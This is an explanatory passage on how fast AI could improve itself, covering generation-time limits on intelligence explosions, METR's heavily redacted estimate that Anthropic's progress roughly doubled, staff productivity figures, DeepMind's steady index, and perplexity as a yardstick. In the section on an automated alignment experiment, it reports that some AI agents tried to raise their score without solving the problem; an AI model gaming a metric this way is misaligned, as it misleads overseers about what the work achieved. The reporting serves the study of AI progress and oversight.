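All the calculations so far treat improvement as continuous, as though better software helped with research as soon as somebody thought of it. In practice, a lab has to find an improvement, build it into a new system, test that system and start using it. Toby Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. He shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Forethought, 2026) that AI ability can't grow to infinity in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero.

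If every round of self-improvement takes three months, there are four rounds in a year. Each round multiplies ability by some finite number, so however large those numbers are, ability is still finite at the end of that year and every later one. But if the first round takes three months and each later round takes three quarters as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into twelve months. Ability then grows without bound within the year, even if each round adds only the same small amount.

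Growth can still be extremely fast if each generation takes a fixed time. If successive three-month generations multiply ability by 2, 4, 8 and 16, ability rises about a thousandfold in the first year. If the pattern continues, it rises about 67-million-fold in the second. This is faster than any exponential growth, but ability remains finite at every date.

Growth of this kind can also occur without separate rounds. In Ord's example, the growth rate of ability, A, is proportional to the logarithm of A. If A goes from 10 to 100 in some period, it reaches 10,000 in the next period of the same length and 100 million in the one after that. Growth models usually make the growth rate a power of A, and in those models any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord therefore thinks researchers have overlooked a class of possible explosions.

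A rapid rise past human reasoning is still possible under his result, because it would take only a finite gain, but retraining time becomes much more important. According to Chan and colleagues, the largest training runs can now take three months or more. If every round of improvement needed a three-month run, ability would have to rise 5.6-fold per round to grow a thousandfold in a year.

Davidson and Eth think labs could shorten training. If a lab learned to train models thirty times as efficiently, it could train a system with ten times as much effective computing power in a third of the time. But a lab that shortens its training runs gets less improvement from each new model. If training efficiency doubles in every round and each run is three quarters as long as the last, the effective computing power behind each new model rises 1.5-fold instead of twofold.

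Shorter runs can still be worth it. A lab that started with a three-month run and then shortened its later runs would finish ten in just over eleven months, and its effective computing power would grow about 58-fold. A lab that kept to three-month runs would finish only three in that time, for an eightfold gain. By the tenth run, however, the faster lab would have only about a week to find the next doubling in efficiency, which would be possible only if its AI researchers had become much more productive. The lab would also need time to test each new system before trusting it with the next round.

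The cycle of copying and retraining may have an advantage here, because developers can keep training the same model instead of starting again. Based on past projects, a round might take roughly three and a half weeks, which would allow about 15 rounds a year. The Navier–Stokes run and its Lean check took four to five days, and AlphaProof's main training took about 20. If each round improved the model by 10%, it would be about four times as good after a year; at 30%, it would be about fifty times as good. However, these projects used different systems, and no lab has reported how much one such round improves a frontier model.

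*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also finds that the length of the development cycle becomes the limit once research itself is very fast. Its model uses a ratio, much like r, that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. When the ratio is below 1, the effect of an improvement weakens from one cycle to the next. The ratio can pass 1 at any level of AI ability, so we could not tell from a system's skill alone whether progress was about to accelerate.

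In the same model, AI progress as a whole can become self-amplifying if labs adopt one another's improvements, even when no single lab's progress would be on its own. An estimate based on one company's data, such as the one from OpenAI's token use, could therefore show feedback too weak to accelerate progress within that company even if progress is accelerating across the industry.

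## How much AI is speeding up AI research so far

Growth models require an estimate of how much AI already helps with AI research, but the companies that could supply one publish little. METR got an unusually close look at one of these companies, Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

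Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR itself warned the speed-up might be limited to well-specified tasks, which software or a language model can grade, and might not extend to messier work.

### What METR saw, and what Anthropic removed

METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, spending on AI agents and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 employees. They did not test the unreleased models themselves. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as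 Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from the company.

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

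Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other labs how to go faster. Even the full report might not settle the question. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it all.

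### From benchmark scores to a rate of progress

The main evidence that remains public is a chart of scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI's method gives each model an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a steepness, α. It chooses the values that best fit the measured scores, using

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

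On this scale, going from 50% to 73% on a benchmark counts as much as going from 73% to 88%. This is a convention, and another reasonable one could stretch one part of the scale and shrink another, which would change how much faster recent progress looks.

METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. It dated unreleased models by when most Anthropic employees could use them. Since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, so a year now brings about as much progress as two years used to. The table shows how the figure changes with the method.

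| Method | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about how task difficulty varies | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, using redacted evidence too | about 2 times (1.3 or 3 would be no surprise) |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it excludes uncertainty from the choice of models and difficulty assumptions, and that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR suggests that the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's own index understated the company's earlier progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

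Estimates of the speed-up also depend heavily on three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October and has not released. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 used earlier data and put the speed-up at 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models. TheZvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could instead suggest that Claude Mythos was a single large jump and the pace otherwise stayed the same.

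The rise in AI ability could reflect a one-time jump, a lasting increase in the rate of progress, or both. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a combination fits quite well, with a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. So the unreleased models make it hard to explain the whole rise by one jump, but a jump may still account for part of it.

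Comparing two straight lines also cannot show whether progress is still accelerating, as it would be in an intelligence explosion. METR says its estimate may be too low, partly because there are signs that some growth rates have recently risen further. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. However, there is only one year of data after the break, which is very little to extrapolate from.

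### Help from AI, or a late start with reasoning models?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It thinks causes other than AI played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, has a rival explanation for that beginning. Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's models started to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and nobody then credited AI assistants, which were still poor. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. If AI help had doubled the pace of the whole field a second time, the best models would now be improving four times as fast as they did before 2024.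 Instead, each company's pace seems to have doubled once, at a different time.

Epoch AI's data make this explanation plausible, because reasoning models have improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models on three of the four measures it examined. But the explanation fits late 2025 better than the following autumn, and METR, which saw evidence that nostalgebraist did not, thinks the causes changed over the year. Outsiders cannot check that judgement. Even Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

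The 80% figure matters for the growth models. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, then without AI Anthropic would still be progressing 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI would be multiplying the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. If AI supplied only half of the increase, it would be multiplying the pace by about 1.3.

AI mostly provides this help by assisting people. One researcher said that the team used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that the team now tries far more of them. METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although staff described "signs of life". The doubling is evidence that AI tools help researchers a great deal, but it is much weaker evidence of what would happen if a model directed thousands of copies of itself, because people at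 Anthropic still direct the work.

METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It holds this view loosely, having changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it got more detailed information.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra explains that the company reaches it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase plausibly comes from AI rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

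Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. A private version of the report was less definite, according to Brinsa. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company added that the true factor might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR said the public document "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

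When Anthropic first filed to sell shares, it wrote that it might meet the threshold imminently. After reading METR's report, Cotra thought the company had already crossed it. On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and specifically not on what it had observed from current ones.

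That is hard to reconcile with METR's estimate, which describes progress that has already happened. Both can be right if they use different baselines. METR's baseline is March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been unusually slow for Anthropic, while the policy's is the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much. Doubling a slow rate would not meet the policy's standard. Nobody outside Anthropic can work out which baseline it used or what it expects from its next models.

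### Why more activity may bring little more progress

Other figures from inside the labs are far more dramatic than a doubling. Anthropic's employees and contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in the years from 2021 to 2024. In informal Slack polls in October, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, roughly double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The poll results appear in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

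Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out what the figure for code implies. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so eight times as much code is not eight times as much research. Suppose output depends on coding and other work in the same way that research effort depended on labour and computing power in the growth models:

output = code^s × other work^(1 − s)

If coding is a share s of a researcher's job and the amount of other work stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^s. Output would double if coding were a third of the job, and would be 2.8 times as high if coding were half. Kwa (2026) finds that under all the standard models he tried, coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done. He stresses that this is his own opinion and that colleagues at METR disagree.

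The estimate assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. If AI takes two lines to do what a programmer did in one, the real increase in code is fourfold, and with coding at a third of the job, output rises only 1.6-fold. According to a reply to Kwa, the writer's team can now test more product ideas at lower cost but finds good ones about as often as before. If research works like that, much of the new code goes into ruling out bad ideas sooner, which saves some time but produces few extra advances.

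Polls are weaker evidence than code counts. METR treated the 12-fold figure as very loose evidence, partly because staff answered by clicking an emoji. Earlier in 2026, METR (2026) criticised the small sample, coarse answer options and framing of a survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report, and found that the company had counted one missing answer as a no. People also misjudge their own speed. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI, but believed it had made them 20% faster.

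METR (2026) repeated that trial with 57 programmers, who listed their tasks in advance so that METR could decide at random which ones they could do with AI. The experiment lost some programmers and tasks because of this rule. A programmer who expects AI to finish a job in ten minutes has little reason to list it and risk spending a full day doing it by hand. METR therefore warned that the true speed-up could be much higher among the missing programmers and tasks, and began to redesign the study.

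OpenAI's numbers show the gap between activity and results most clearly. Naam reports that the company uses 124 times as many tokens per researcher and runs 1.6 times as many experiments, so each experiment now takes about 78 times as many tokens. Neither number measures how much the company learned from the experiments, which is the quantity the growth models depend on.

### Eight hundred hours on a safety problem

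*Automated Alignment Researchers*, published in April 2026, reports an Anthropic experiment that did measure results. The company had nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 work on an open problem in AI safety research, which is how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's guidance. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI more capable than they are.

The score is the share of the gap that a method recovers. For example, if the weak model gets 60% on a test and the strong model could reach 80% with perfect guidance, a method that brings the strong model to 75% by training it under the weak model has recovered three quarters of the gap. Two of Anthropic's researchers spent seven days improving four known methods and recovered 23%. The agents had a shared forum and could submit their methods for scoring. After five more days and a total of 800 hours of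 work, the agents had recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000.

The comparison somewhat favors the agents, since two people working for a week put in far fewer than 800 hours. The problem also suited them because a program could score each attempt. Some agents looked for ways to raise the score without solving the problem. Their best method still recovered 94% of the gap on new mathematics problems, but only 47% on programming. When Anthropic tried that method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, the method made no statistically significant difference. So agents can already beat researchers at improving a score on a small model. Lambert considers turning such an improvement into a better product most of the difficulty, and agents' ability to do that remains largely untested.

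### Google DeepMind's steady pace

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, although one model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend. The company attributed that score to more computing power and greater investment by the organisation.

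In an interview, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 29, 2026).

These statements can both be true. Suppose ideas are getting harder to find, so that without AI the lab's pace would have fallen to two thirds of what it was. If AI makes research 1.5 times as fast, the pace stays the same. A third of the progress then depends on AI, and the index still rises in a straight line. Kavukcuoglu may also have had in mind work done after the period the October report covers. The explanations for Argon are harder to reconcile, because the company credited money and chips while its chief credited AI. A remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend, so the October report deserves more weight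 for the period it covers.

It is harder to say why Anthropic would have sped up when Google did not. Anthropic may use AI in research more effectively, or it may have been catching up after a slow period, as nostalgebraist suspects. The two companies also use different indices, and METR's figure for Anthropic falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models.

The public version of the Epoch index covers the whole industry. From September 2024, the best score rose by about 14 points a year. GPT-6 Astra reached 169 in September 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on its release in November, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it about a week later. At 14 points a year, that five-point gain should have taken a little over four months, but it took about two. Because the best score always rises in steps, one early step is only weak evidence of acceleration. The public index also leaves out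 models that companies use internally for months before release, and those are the most likely to be helping with research.

### Algorithms and computing power

A speed-up that came from buying more chips would be little evidence of AI's contribution. In December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures on this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which attributes most of the growth in models' abilities in recent years to better algorithms. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to the Chinese report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (IT之家). This agrees with METR's finding that training compute did not cause the acceleration.

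Kaplan was replying to OpenAI's proposal, in *People must remain in control of the future*, to use perplexity as the main yardstick for shared limits on AI, alongside other tests. Perplexity is another way to express pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. The loss for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the token that came next, and researchers average this over a large body of text. Its advantage is that it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of exam questions.

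It also misses nearly everything that reinforcement learning adds. Kaplan compared the losses of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 predicts text best, yet scores well below both reasoning models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss, while their index scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

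The loss of OpenAI's models improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. TheZvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that it began to improve again with GPT-5.3 and has fallen a long way since, with a further drop for the next internal model. TheZvi takes this as more evidence that progress is accelerating. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the loss curve may come from the way OpenAI measured it, and the company admits that it tested on a small amount of text. Even if the sudden improvement is real, its cause is unclear, because larger training runs and better algorithms both lower the loss.

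Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Labs find better algorithms by running experiments, which need chips just as training does. METR's finding about training compute therefore doesn't show how much of Anthropic's speed-up came from having more chips for experiments and how much came from AI helping people choose, program and interpret those experiments.
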